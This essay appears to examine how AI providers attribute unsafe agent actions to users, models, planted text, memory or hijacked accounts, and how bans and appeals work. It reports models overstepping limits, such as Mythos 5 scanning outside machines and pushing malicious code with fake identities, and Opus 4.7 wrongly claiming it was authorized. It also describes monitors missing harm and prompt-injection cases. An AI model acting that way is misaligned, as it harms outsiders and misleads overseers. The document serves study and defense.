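Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. But in the incident with an internal research model, the monitor would probably have found nothing if the model hadn't written down the harm it was causing. A careful investigator would have the runs graded both with and without the reasoning.

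The study also measured how long a reminder keeps working, by inserting a user message stating that only systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When one, two or three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, the share fell to 55%, 45% and 40%, respectively.

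The agent could therefore still scan other machines even if the website owner told it at the start to leave them alone. Three turns are few compared with a 200-step migration, but Mythos 5 was already misbehaving when it got the reminder, and an instruction given before anything has gone wrong may hold better. Either way, the instruction in the log is evidence in the owner's favor.

### Permission, luck and training

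Claude Opus 4.7 reacted to different cues. It had already identified the company it was attacking as real, so more evidence of that didn't change its behavior, but signs that it lacked permission did. The table shows how often it went on to access the company's systems in any way, including just reading pages.

| Edit to the transcript | Share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's systems |
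|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note in the user's turn that access was prohibited | 0% |

When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorized, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorized it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

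The internal research model's session shows how much can depend on luck. The model broke into an outside system, recognized a real company's name and stopped. In reruns from the same point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the company name was made up, so the real name had an effect, but a small one. The log alone would have made the model seem far more cautious than it was.

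The researchers also started the model's reasoning with a sentence they wrote. The model stopped every time when the sentence stated that the situation was real, and in 14% of reruns when it was neutral, more than twice the original share. An investigator who tried only the first sentence would have attributed the whole change to its meaning, but the neutral result suggests that inserting any sentence may have a small effect.

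Anthropic put other models into the same sessions for a single turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, it held back in about 23% of reruns, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 held back every time. In the research model's session, Opus 5 almost never held back. Testing Opus 5 in only one of these sessions would have led to the wrong conclusion about how it behaves in the other.

Resampling can't find causes that lie in a model's training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish the work. It released the other, which its staff found more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behavior. Someone would need the company's own records to discover this, and a customer whose account has been flagged can't see them.

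### What the British replays add

The hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 in July was part of a larger test of 122 runs with seven models, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

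AISI had not told the agents to keep away from outsiders. In some runs, its instructions also contained a mistake that seemed to rule out any permitted solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with the faulty instructions. But AISI also saw out-of-scope actions in runs where the instructions were sound, so the mistake explains only part of what happened.

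In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the session from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. When a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They tested nine levels, from none to all 16, with 25 runs at each.

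After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still went on with the attack, or at least prepared one, in every rerun. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 reruns. With so few reruns, the true rate could be as low as 87% without that section and anywhere from 4% to 30% with it.

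Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where their own answers had indicated that doing so would cause real harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. A provider that asks its model "was this request harmful?" after a flag should likewise expect the answer to depend on how the question is worded.

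The summary from Mythos 5's session called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones before starting the replays. Their runs with no added information were therefore not exact repeats of the incident. That made sense for testing how the model handles accurate information, but it would be wrong for a customer's case. If a migration agent had summarized its work as "the user asked for a check of all linked machines", that false summary might have caused the scan, and a rerun that corrected it would miss the cause.

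### Where the two investigations differ

Anthropic published its own analysis of the AISI incident on the same day in October. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst among the models they compared and that newer models did much better. XenoSpectrum points out that they differ on why the newer models improved. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized a test. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher rates in the newer Claude models.

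Anthropic has one experiment that supports its explanation. In September, it compared two models developed from the same half-trained version of Mythos 5. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the model with more training on respecting limits averaged about 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. So training seems to matter. But those scores also come from simulated scenarios, and the extra training could have made the model better at recognizing them as simulated. Both explanations may well be true.

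The organizations' simulations also produced very different rates for the same models.

| Model | Anthropic, September: at least one severely harmful action | AISI, October: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its simulator tried to provoke them. Comparisons within one setup are more reliable. Anthropic says it has the most confidence in results that compare grades across conditions, and the same should hold for reruns of a customer's session.

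These studies examine why a model acted, not whether a customer is guilty. The testers set the tasks themselves and knew that nobody wanted to attack a stranger, whereas a provider looking at the migration doesn't know what the user wanted. The studies show that resampling works on sessions of well over a thousand steps, and that it can overturn an explanation that seemed reasonable from the log.

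### How reruns can mislead

Anthropic warns that its models may partly have been continuing the harmful behavior already in their context. XenoSpectrum similarly summarizes the October findings as showing that recognizing harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. If an investigator restarts the migration after the agent has prepared its scan, the agent may well go ahead whatever the request says, and the reruns won't show any effect the user's words had.

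If the investigator reruns the conversation from an earlier point, the user's later messages may respond to things the agent no longer says. The investigator can keep those messages, although they may not fit, or have another model play the user. But that model needs to be told what the user wants, which is what the provider is trying to find out.

Reruns of an agent also need a simulated outside world, since the provider can't scan the stranger's machine another 200 times. In both investigations, a model made up the results of commands, and the model under test sometimes noticed they were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in their simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the command results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%. The researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because of its high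 rate. A model that recognizes the simulation may scan more or less often than it would in a real session.

Graders make mistakes too. If a grader misses a share *m* of unsafe runs and wrongly marks a share *f* of safe ones, an observed rate *q* corresponds to a true rate of

*r* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

If the grader misses 10% of unsafe runs (*m*) and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones (*f*), the 140 runs graded unsafe in the illustrative example correspond to a true rate of about 77%, and the 4 correspond to a true rate of zero. In the rare-failure case, the counts of 3 and 2 are lower than the grader's false alarms alone would produce. A person should read those five runs, which takes little time.

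The correction works only if the grader errs equally often on both versions. An alarming phrase in the request may make a grader stricter with everything that follows, and then the phrase will seem to cause unsafe outputs that it didn't cause. The provider can avoid this by hiding the request and giving the grader a list of permitted machines instead.

Often the provider will not have stored enough of the session to rerun it faithfully. If the provider has retired the model, a rerun on its successor only shows how the successor responds. Mythos 5.1 behaved so differently from Mythos 5 that reruns on the newer model could make a user's wording look harmless when it wasn't, or make a common failure look rare. Providers could prevent both problems by keeping old models and storing the full context of a session until any appeal is over.

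Rerunning takes so much computation that it is practical only for serious cases. Four conditions of 200 runs each would mean repeating the migration 800 times, which is 160,000 steps at 200 steps per migration. Starting each run shortly before the scan and stopping after ten steps would reduce that to 8,000, and many cases need fewer runs. If 14 of 20 runs are unsafe with the original wording and none of 20 are with the neutral wording, the wording clearly matters. The investigator should decide in advance when to stop adding runs, because someone who continues until the result looks convincing will eventually find an effect that isn't there.

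For some content, a provider can't rerun the conversation. For example, it could not generate hundreds of images of child sexual abuse to learn how often its model makes them.

Privacy problems are harder to solve with money. A rerun processes the customer's files and messages again, and people may have to read the results. Testing other companies' models would mean sending those companies the customer's data. For the July incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each could analyze the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information. A provider could limit access to a customer's session in the same way if the customer agreed. If the customer has the only copy of the log, the provider can't start without that consent, and a customer who has just lost an account may not trust the provider with the log.

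## When did neither the user nor the model start it?

Suppose reruns of the migration show that the agent scans the stranger's machine only when its context contains a particular passage. The user may not have written that passage. It could be a line planted in the old site's files, a note in the agent's long-term memory, or an instruction from the hosting company. The request could also have come from someone else signed in to the account. A reviewer who can blame only the user or the model will get all four cases wrong.

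### Planted text

Prompt injection is the easiest of these causes to spot, provided the log includes what the agent read. *TRACE* describes a session in which a user asks an agent to read the latest email about a project. The email contains instructions to look up a flight and send a summary to an outside address, and the agent follows them. The paper's own detector and a comparison model both classified the session as safe, probably because nothing in it sounds alarming. If the log left out the email's text, a reviewer would see an agent sending private travel details to a stranger for no apparent reason, and would probably blame the model.

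Planted text can also make the user look guilty. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent sessions for testing safety judges, lists malicious instructions inside an otherwise harmless user prompt as one source of risk. If the website owner pastes a setup guide from a forum into the chat, the log records any line planted in it as the owner's own words. The collection also covers tools that return altered results. The log then shows a normal call to a trusted program followed by a strange action, which again makes the model look at fault.

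*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that traces a suspicious action back to its source. The program finds the user request that came before the action and spells out what that request authorizes, including ordinary preparation such as finding a file before sending it. It then uses the agent's written reasoning to link each step to the material that prompted it, and follows the unauthorized steps back to the first one. If the chain begins with outside material, the program reports an injection. Otherwise it reports no injection, since the agent may have misunderstood the request or made an error.

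The researchers tested the method on 600 sessions with successful injections, mixed with logs of 1,800 ordinary requests. It found the exact line where the planted text had entered in 94% of the sessions with injections. In a smaller test, they replaced the detailed list of authorized actions with a language model's direct judgment, and accuracy fell from 91% to 64%.

These figures measure how well the program traces a known injection, but not how well it distinguishes an injection from a model's own mistake, because the researchers did not run the full trace on sessions without an attack. The program could easily misclassify the migration case. The stranger's address came from an old configuration file, so the chain might begin with outside material even though the file contains no instruction. Somebody would have to read the passage to see whether it contains an instruction to scan or only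 an address. Mistakes by the agent alone were not rare. In 100 sessions without any injection, 25 of the 394 steps that the researchers could check went beyond the user's request.

General-purpose judges do much worse. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) has a model decide whether the risk came from the user's request, the environment, the tools or the agent's own reasoning. Its successor, *AgentDoG2* (2026), divides these into 18 sources. The best model identified the right source in 61.8% of the unsafe sessions in *ATBench*. On a harder set averaging 49 tool calls per session, the best result was 45.7%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. In some of these errors, the model probably confused two similar sources, which would not change who gets the blame. Even so, a provider should not close an account because a model identified the user as the source.

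### Altered memory

An agent with long-term memory can follow an instruction that entered its memory weeks before the session. In the migration, the log would show an ordinary request, a note from the agent's memory, and a scan. Because the agent seems to have written the note itself, the scan looks like a model failure.

Chen and colleagues point out that, even without an attacker, legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely or gives it more authority than it originally had. An agent might note that one customer wanted every linked machine checked, and later treat the note as a rule for all customers. Stopping one scan would leave the note in place, so the agent could follow it again during the next migration.

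In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad and colleagues tested whether existing methods can recognize altered memory as a cause of harm. Three agents with a shared memory wrote business reports. The researchers added a document to the memory that read like company policy, and the agents then included customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules told them to leave out. The researchers applied three published methods for diagnosing agent failures to 64 cases of confirmed harm, all caused by the altered memory.

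| Method, as the paper names it | Blamed the memory | Blamed the model | Called the case ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-counterfactual | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Log-correlation | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Chain-of-thought attention | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The paper compares these results with an accuracy of 53.5% on ordinary agent failures. A method with that accuracy would miss all 64 cases with a probability of 0.465⁶⁴, or about 5 in 10²², so chance does not explain the first method's failure. Chance could easily explain the second method's 50%, which is only two cases short of the baseline. The paper counts the third method's answers as wrong, on the assumption that an organization receiving them would retrain the model anyway. But "memory_ambiguous" gives an investigator good reason to check the memory, which makes it more useful than a confident wrong answer.

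### Can session evidence separate the causes?

Ahad and colleagues argue that stronger methods alone wouldn't solve the problem. Their proof compares two systems. In one, a sound model reads the planted document and breaks the privacy rule. In the other, harmless filler takes the document's place in memory, and a badly trained model breaks the rule just as often. The safety classifiers find nothing wrong in either. If the log is equally likely under both explanations, it can't help an auditor choose between them, just as a sentence can't show whether a user is malicious if malicious and innocent users are equally likely to type it.

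The argument fails if an auditor has a record that differs between the two systems. The paper defines the session log to include the text the agents retrieved, and one system retrieved a policy document while the other retrieved filler. The proof treats the two as equivalent because the planted document looks legitimate, but an auditor who can look up who added it, and when, doesn't have to rely on its appearance.

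The model's written reasoning can also help an investigator decide which document to check first. For 59 of 65 planted documents, the model wrote that it was including the identifier because the document required it. But a badly trained model could cite a document as a pretext, and Anthropic's study of its break-ins showed how misleading written reasoning can be.

The paper also says *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can't tell the two causes apart. That seems true only if the testers leave the memory connected. With an empty memory, the sound model should stop breaking the rule and the badly trained one should keep breaking it.

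One of the paper's remedies applies counterfactual resampling to memory. It removes memory entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the work until the harm stops. It found the planted entry in 21 of the 24 cases where the harm could be reproduced. It raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%. The researchers revised the experiment over six rounds and reported the last as definitive, and two of the earlier rounds had one false alarm each. In the three cases it missed, one model kept writing patient identifiers even after the planted entry was removed, apparently because the material in memory was full of clinical terms.

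A second remedy labels every uploaded document as external and removes certain instructions from it before an agent reads it. It stopped 107 of 110 attacks. An earlier system that kept its labels for only one session lost them in 101 of the 110 cases, and all 101 attacks succeeded. The label therefore has to stay with the text across sessions. Even then, an agent may summarize an external document and save the summary as an internal note, which no longer shows where its content came from.

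The proof is a good reason to investigate more than just the model. The cause may still be knowable, since the paper's remedies use records that a provider or operator could keep.

### Finding the passage that mattered

A long session can contain hundreds of passages, and a reviewer can't research the origin of each one. *Context traceback* narrows the search to the passages that most influenced a particular output. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this with *attention weights*, numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly each earlier word, or piece of a word, affects the one the model is writing.

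The method takes in the user's instruction, the material the model read, and the bad output, which somebody must already have identified. It then works as follows:

1. Split the material into passages, for example of 100 words each.
2. Run the instruction, the material and the output through a model, and measure how much attention the output pays to each word.
3. Score each passage by its five highest words only, because the weights on the others are mostly noise.
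4. Repeat this 30 times, each time with a random 40% of the passages, and combine the scores.
5. Return the passages with the highest scores, normally five.

The random selections help when several planted passages push toward the same output and divide the attention between them. With *C*⁽ᵇ⁾ for the *b*-th selection and *e* for the score from step 3, the final score of passage *Cₜ* is

αₜ = (1/*B*) Σ_b 1[*Cₜ* ∈ *C*⁽ᵇ⁾] · *e*(*C*⁽ᵇ⁾, *Cₜ*)

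where *B* is 30 and the term in square brackets counts as 1 if the selection includes the passage and 0 if it doesn't.

On three sets of long documents with planted instructions, precision was 0.96 to 0.99 and recall 0.78 to 0.85. Recall was lower partly because the planted text often covered more than five passages. With false information planted in a knowledge database, both measures ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. A trace on the long documents took 19 to 44 seconds, compared with about six minutes or more for the strongest earlier method. In one demonstration on an 18,350-word research paper, the passage containing a hidden request for a positive review ranked first.

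Outsiders can't see the attention weights of closed models, so Wang and colleagues used a small open model as a stand-in. In their tests, removing the stand-in's top five passages from material that had misled GPT-5 cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. A provider could use its own model's weights and would not need to assume that a stand-in attends to the same passages.

A passage can score high without being malicious, and the method returns five passages even if nobody planted anything. The researchers therefore passed the top three to separate injection detectors. The detectors wrongly flagged 6% of clean samples and missed 0% to 21% of attacks, depending on the attack type. Without the traceback step, one detector flagged every clean document.

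AttnTrace also can't compare a document's contribution to an unsafe output with the user's or the model's. It scores only the material the model read, not the user's instruction, and it doesn't trace outputs to the model's training. MTAG-Probe looks for causes only in the user's turns, so on the same session AttnTrace would attribute the output to a document and MTAG-Probe to a user message. An investigator could score the user's messages alongside the documents, but would first need to test whether the scores are comparable.

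### Instructions the user never sees

If the hosting company has told its agent to check every linked machine, the website owner sees only the request and its result, not that instruction. The provider receives the operator's instructions with each request, so a reviewer with the full text could find the cause. To a reviewer with only a short sample or a summary, it would seem that the agent overreached or that the owner wanted the scan. The owner can hardly cite an instruction they have never seen in their defense. Text that a provider adds to the system prompt can create the same problem.

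A single action can also have several sources. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline's agent that cancels a booking. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain the decision to cancel, while the booking number comes from the customer's request. In the migration, the agent scanned because of the hosting company's instruction, but it got the address from the old configuration file. A reviewer who traced only the address would look for the cause in the owner's files and miss the instruction.

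Liu and colleagues built a system that answers such questions from the log. It found the right source for 64.5% of 1,041 test questions, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model. It can suggest where to look, but it can't establish the source on its own, because more than a third of its answers were wrong. The researchers state that they trace what the visible record supports, not what happened inside the model. If the log omits the operator's instructions, the system will attribute the scan to something else.

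When an operator's instruction did cause the scan, the provider has no reason to sanction the user, whatever the operator's legal position may be.

### When somebody else signed in

If an account is stolen, its log may show someone openly asking for malware. An intent classifier would label the request malicious, and reruns would show that its wording caused the unsafe output. Both findings would be correct, but the account holder didn't write the request. Analyzing the conversation more thoroughly would only make the provider more confident in blaming the wrong person.

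Sign-in data can help show whether an account was stolen, but it seldom settles a case alone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of accounts with openly malicious requests are stolen. A sign-in from a new device comes shortly before the requests in 80% of the thefts, but also in 10% of the other cases, because people buy phones and travel. A new device then raises the chance of theft from 5% to about 30%. That justifies temporarily locking the account and contacting the owner some other way, but not clearing the owner or imposing a permanent ban. Dishonest users can also claim that somebody stole their password, so the provider can't rely on that claim alone.

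Misuse is harder to attribute when people share an account. If five employees use one login from the same office, the log may contain one person's migration and another's scam, and the device and location may look normal for both. The account holder looks guilty because the provider has no other name on record. Separate logins or a safety identifier for each person would solve most of this.

### Records that would settle the cause

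| Record | What it should contain | What it could show about the migration | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of each passage | Who wrote or uploaded the text and how it reached the model, including through summaries | An outsider wrote the line that asks for a scan | Whether that line caused the scan |
| Memory history | The author and date of each entry, later changes, and the sessions that used it | The instruction was in memory before this customer arrived | Whether its effects survive deletion |
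| Tool results | The exact text each tool returned and the tool's description at the time | What the agent had read before it scanned | Whether the tool itself was trustworthy |
| Operator and provider instructions | The exact version in force during the session | The hosting company told the agent to check linked machines | Whether the user also wanted the scan |
| Sign-in data | Times, devices, networks, API keys and recent password changes | A stranger was probably using the account | Which of several people sharing a login typed the request |

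The first four records identify candidates, and a rerun without the suspect text can then test whether it mattered.

Different parties often hold these records. The provider has the sign-in data, while the operator may run the memory and the tools. An operator under suspicion would have a motive to change its records, but Yao and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the logs. A provider could store a hash of each instruction, tool result and memory entry when the model reads it. The operator could then keep the confidential text and later prove that it was unchanged.

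The records also have to last long enough. Providers commonly delete prompts and responses after 30 days, but a note in an agent's memory can influence sessions for months. The note's history should therefore last at least as long as the note, or an investigator who finds the note will have no way to learn who put it there.

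## What happens to people who are wrongly blamed?

If a provider wrongly blames the website owner for the port scan, the owner may lose a single reply or an account with years of work in it. In the worst case, the police may stop trusting the owner. How easily the owner can correct the mistake depends on what the provider discloses about its reasons and on who reads the appeal.

### From a weaker model to a police report

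The mildest measures affect a single request. A provider can block the reply or pass the request to a less capable model. With GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, OpenAI sent requests that looked like suspicious hacking to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that "legitimate or non-cybersecurity activity may occasionally be flagged". Users could regain access to the stronger model by proving their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber program. OpenAI also planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, which would limit the damage from a wrong guess.

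A weaker model might make more mistakes in the migration, but it would probably still move the website. The user does need to know about the switch to contest it. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests about building advanced AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company apologized and made the switch visible after researchers complained. Those downgrades did not target suspected abuse, but a provider could hide an abuse measure the same way.

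A warning does the user little immediate harm, although OpenAI may count it as a past violation when choosing a later sanction. A ban does much more, because the user can lose unfinished work, old conversations and a paid subscription. In the forum thread *OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9*, a user complains that they can't download their data or find out how to have it deleted. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that banned individual users can still log in to export their data, though the company may restrict what they get, depending on the violation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company may also ban a person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

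With Google, users also worry about losing their email and photos. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a developer who lost a Google account in November while completing an identity check for Antigravity, the company's coding tool. Google said its anti-hijacking systems had suspended the account by mistake and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use. It added that when someone misuses Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns the user first and then disables only that service. Its terms for the Gemini API are stricter, since they allow an account closure to extend to other Google services.

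The developer got the account back within a day, after millions of people saw the complaint and a Google DeepMind employee promised to help. As Sharma points out, most people in that position can only use the appeal form.

A report to outside authorities is harder to undo. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, so this figure doesn't show how many people were reported. OpenAI's 2025 report on child safety says these reports may contain the illegal content and information about "the user responsible" for it, and that the center reviews them and sends them to the police.

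Anthropic sent the center 15,079 reports in the same six months, and 84% of them came from hash matches with known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for material not yet in the databases, where mistakes are more likely. Neither company's totals show how many reports concerned model-generated content or how many turned out to be wrong.

### Notice and appeal

The routes for contesting a decision differ mainly in how the user gets to the form.

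| Provider | Notice | How to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An email after a deactivation; earlier warnings for some violations | The link in the email or a web form; help-center chat if no email arrived |
| Anthropic | Warnings for suspected violations; a notice at login if an organization is on hold | A form that requires logging in to the banned account; a review button for organizations; email for warnings |
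| Google: Gemini and Antigravity | A warning before it disables the service, as its standard approach | An appeal form; in more cases, verification by text message |
| Microsoft: hosted OpenAI models | An email to the business customer | The customer can usually explain or fix the behavior, unless the abuse is severe or recurring |
| AWS: Amazon Bedrock | An email with questions about the possible violation | A reply to that email |

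OpenAI asks people who appeal to give their account identifiers and any relevant context about their use. It is difficult to know what context is relevant if the notice names only a category. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user asks which request triggered the warning, because the email didn't include enough detail to tell.

A notice that mentions only "Cyber Abuse" is a particular problem for people whose model failed. A website owner who doesn't know that the model ran a port scan will probably reply that they were just moving a website. A reviewer who can see the scan in the log may think they are lying. If the notice gave the time of the scan and the address, the owner could look up the command, find the old configuration file and send it in.

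Providers have a reason to be vague, since attackers can learn from a detailed notice which requests to disguise. But the time and type of an action reveal little about how a classifier works, and the user could often find the action in their own session history anyway.

### The complaints about OpenAI's "Cyber Abuse" bans

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI admitted that an "issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", according to status updates reproduced in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). OpenAI restored access that day. More users complained over the following weeks, many of them about being deactivated for "Cyber Abuse" after using Codex.

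The thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* begins with a user who had Trusted Access approval and had used Codex for security work for weeks or months. Another user with a similar approval reported the same problem. A third said a bot rejected their appeal within ten minutes. Some of the posts may be unrelated to hacking, since one describes a billing problem with a subscription bought through Google Play.

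An OpenAI employee replied that the team was investigating the bans but couldn't give a timeframe. One user later got their account back, with an email that read "We have determined that we incorrectly deactivated your account access". Their paid subscription was not restored with it. The email is the best evidence in the thread because it comes from OpenAI, but it confirms only one mistake and doesn't include the cause.

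In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe, a recruiter, reports pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for security jobs. The résumés contained phrases such as "penetration testing" and "exploit development" because the candidates had done that work for clients. OpenAI rejected the recruiter's appeal of the deactivation and wrote that it would not consider further requests. After the forum post, an employee moved the case to a private support ticket.

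The team that had scanned its own app for weaknesses also received a final rejection, and an employee followed up on the case only after the forum post appeared. Neither thread records an outcome. If a forum post can reopen a case that the appeals process has closed, people who don't know about the forum are at a disadvantage.

The developer who was using Codex for a server migration posted earlier, apparently in December 2025. The deactivation notice cited a "safety violation" rather than cyber abuse. According to *False Positive Account Deactivation*, the notice had no appeal link and told the user to contact the help center. The deactivation caused errors that stopped the user from opening the help chat, and the user sent OpenAI screen recordings as proof. Ten days after the ban, the user was still waiting and said that support had stopped replying.

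Most of these users describe false alarms. The complaint closest to misattribution is *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, in which a user says Codex rapidly retried background requests on its own during a week of technical problems. If so, OpenAI punished a customer for what its own software did, although the issue was the volume of requests, not unsafe content. The user says an "AI-assisted support" message denied the appeal.

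Few banned users complain that the model was at fault, but this is weak evidence that wrongful bans of this kind are rare. Users can't complain about something the model did if they never noticed it, and a ban notice without details doesn't help them find out.

The posts are also one-sided, and people who did break the rules have reason to call their ban a false positive. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a user on Google's developer forum describes a suspension as a false positive and suspects a browser extension that tracked usage limits. A reply quotes the terms of service, which forbid using third-party tools with the product. The user may have broken that rule without meaning any harm. Some claims are untrue. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn’t real* covers a post that spread widely on X before Anthropic denied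 it.

People argued over who introduced forbidden content before there were coding agents. In 2021 Latitude, the company behind the text adventure game AI Dungeon, began to filter players' stories for sexual content involving children. The game used an OpenAI model to continue each story, so a flagged passage could mix the player's words with the model's. Players complained that the filter flagged harmless phrases and that the model could bring up forbidden material unasked. Knowing who wrote the first forbidden sentence doesn't always show who was responsible, because a player can steer the model toward it over many turns without writing it, or can ignore it when the model produces it.

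### What the reversal figures can show

Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals. The table combines Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with its predecessors: *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January 2026 edition. The campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces Anthropic's appeal figures for late 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded totals.

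| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct mistakes. The mix of bans may also have changed, since the total includes violations of the company's terms and accounts from unsupported regions. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason, so most may be unrelated to unsafe outputs. Some reversals will also result from appeals made in an earlier period.

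It would be easy to read the 2026 figures as an error rate of 0.4%, which is 42,000 reversals divided by 11.4 million bans. That would be right only if every wrongly banned user appealed and reviewers granted all of those appeals, and nobody else's. Let *R* be the number of reversals, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *g* the share of their appeals that reviewers grant. Leaving aside guilty users who talk their way back in, the number of wrongful bans is

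*W* = *R* / (*a* × *g*)

Anthropic publishes neither *a* nor *g*. The following values are illustrative.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Share of those appeals that reviewers grant | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 75% | 224,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7% |
| 3.5%, the average for all banned accounts | 100% | 1.2 million | 11% |

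The last row probably underestimates how many people appeal. Spammers can open accounts in bulk and have little reason to fight for each one, so innocent users surely appeal more often than average. But many of them will give up, open an account with a competitor or never find the appeal form. The true number could lie anywhere in this range, or above it if reviewers reject most justified appeals.

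Reviewers can easily repeat the original mistake if they work from the same record. In the migration, the owner looks guilty in a log without the configuration file, and the classifier, the first reviewer and the person who reads the appeal all rely on that log. Their agreement adds little because all three are missing the same fact. A review would be more useful if it included new evidence, such as the user's files, the operator's instructions or a rerun of the session.

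Reversals on appeal are an even worse measure of misattributions than of false alarms, because a provider could correct nearly all its false alarms this way and hardly any of its misattributions. In the recruiter's case, a reviewer who reads the résumés can see that nothing unsafe happened. In the migration case, a reviewer who checks the flag finds a real scan of a stranger's machine and may uphold the ban in good faith.

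Outside reviewers have the same trouble getting the record. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users take some disputes with online platforms to independent bodies. One of these, the Appeals Centre, handles complaints about social media. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide the content in the vast majority of the Centre's cases about suspended accounts.

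*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested with them. That is roughly three times Anthropic's latest reversal rate, but the platforms' figure covers removed posts and reduced visibility as well as lost accounts, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether Anthropic rejects too many appeals.

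OpenAI's main transparency page gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals, but the company publishes European figures separately. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI files warnings under "suspension" and counts each measure separately when it takes several over one piece of content. Counting every suspension as a lost account would therefore greatly overstate the number of people shut out.

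### Choosing an action when the cause is uncertain

In *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), Wilson, Goh and colleagues at Meta argue that a system that fights abuse should aim to decide what to do about a user, rather than to label the user benign or malicious. Besides ignoring or banning a user, a service can show a warning, slow the user down, ask for proof of identity or collect more evidence. A milder measure does less harm when the classifier is wrong, so the service can use it on more of the people it suspects.

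They treat the choice as an optimization problem. In slightly simplified notation, the system assigns an action *aₑ* to each account *e* so as to

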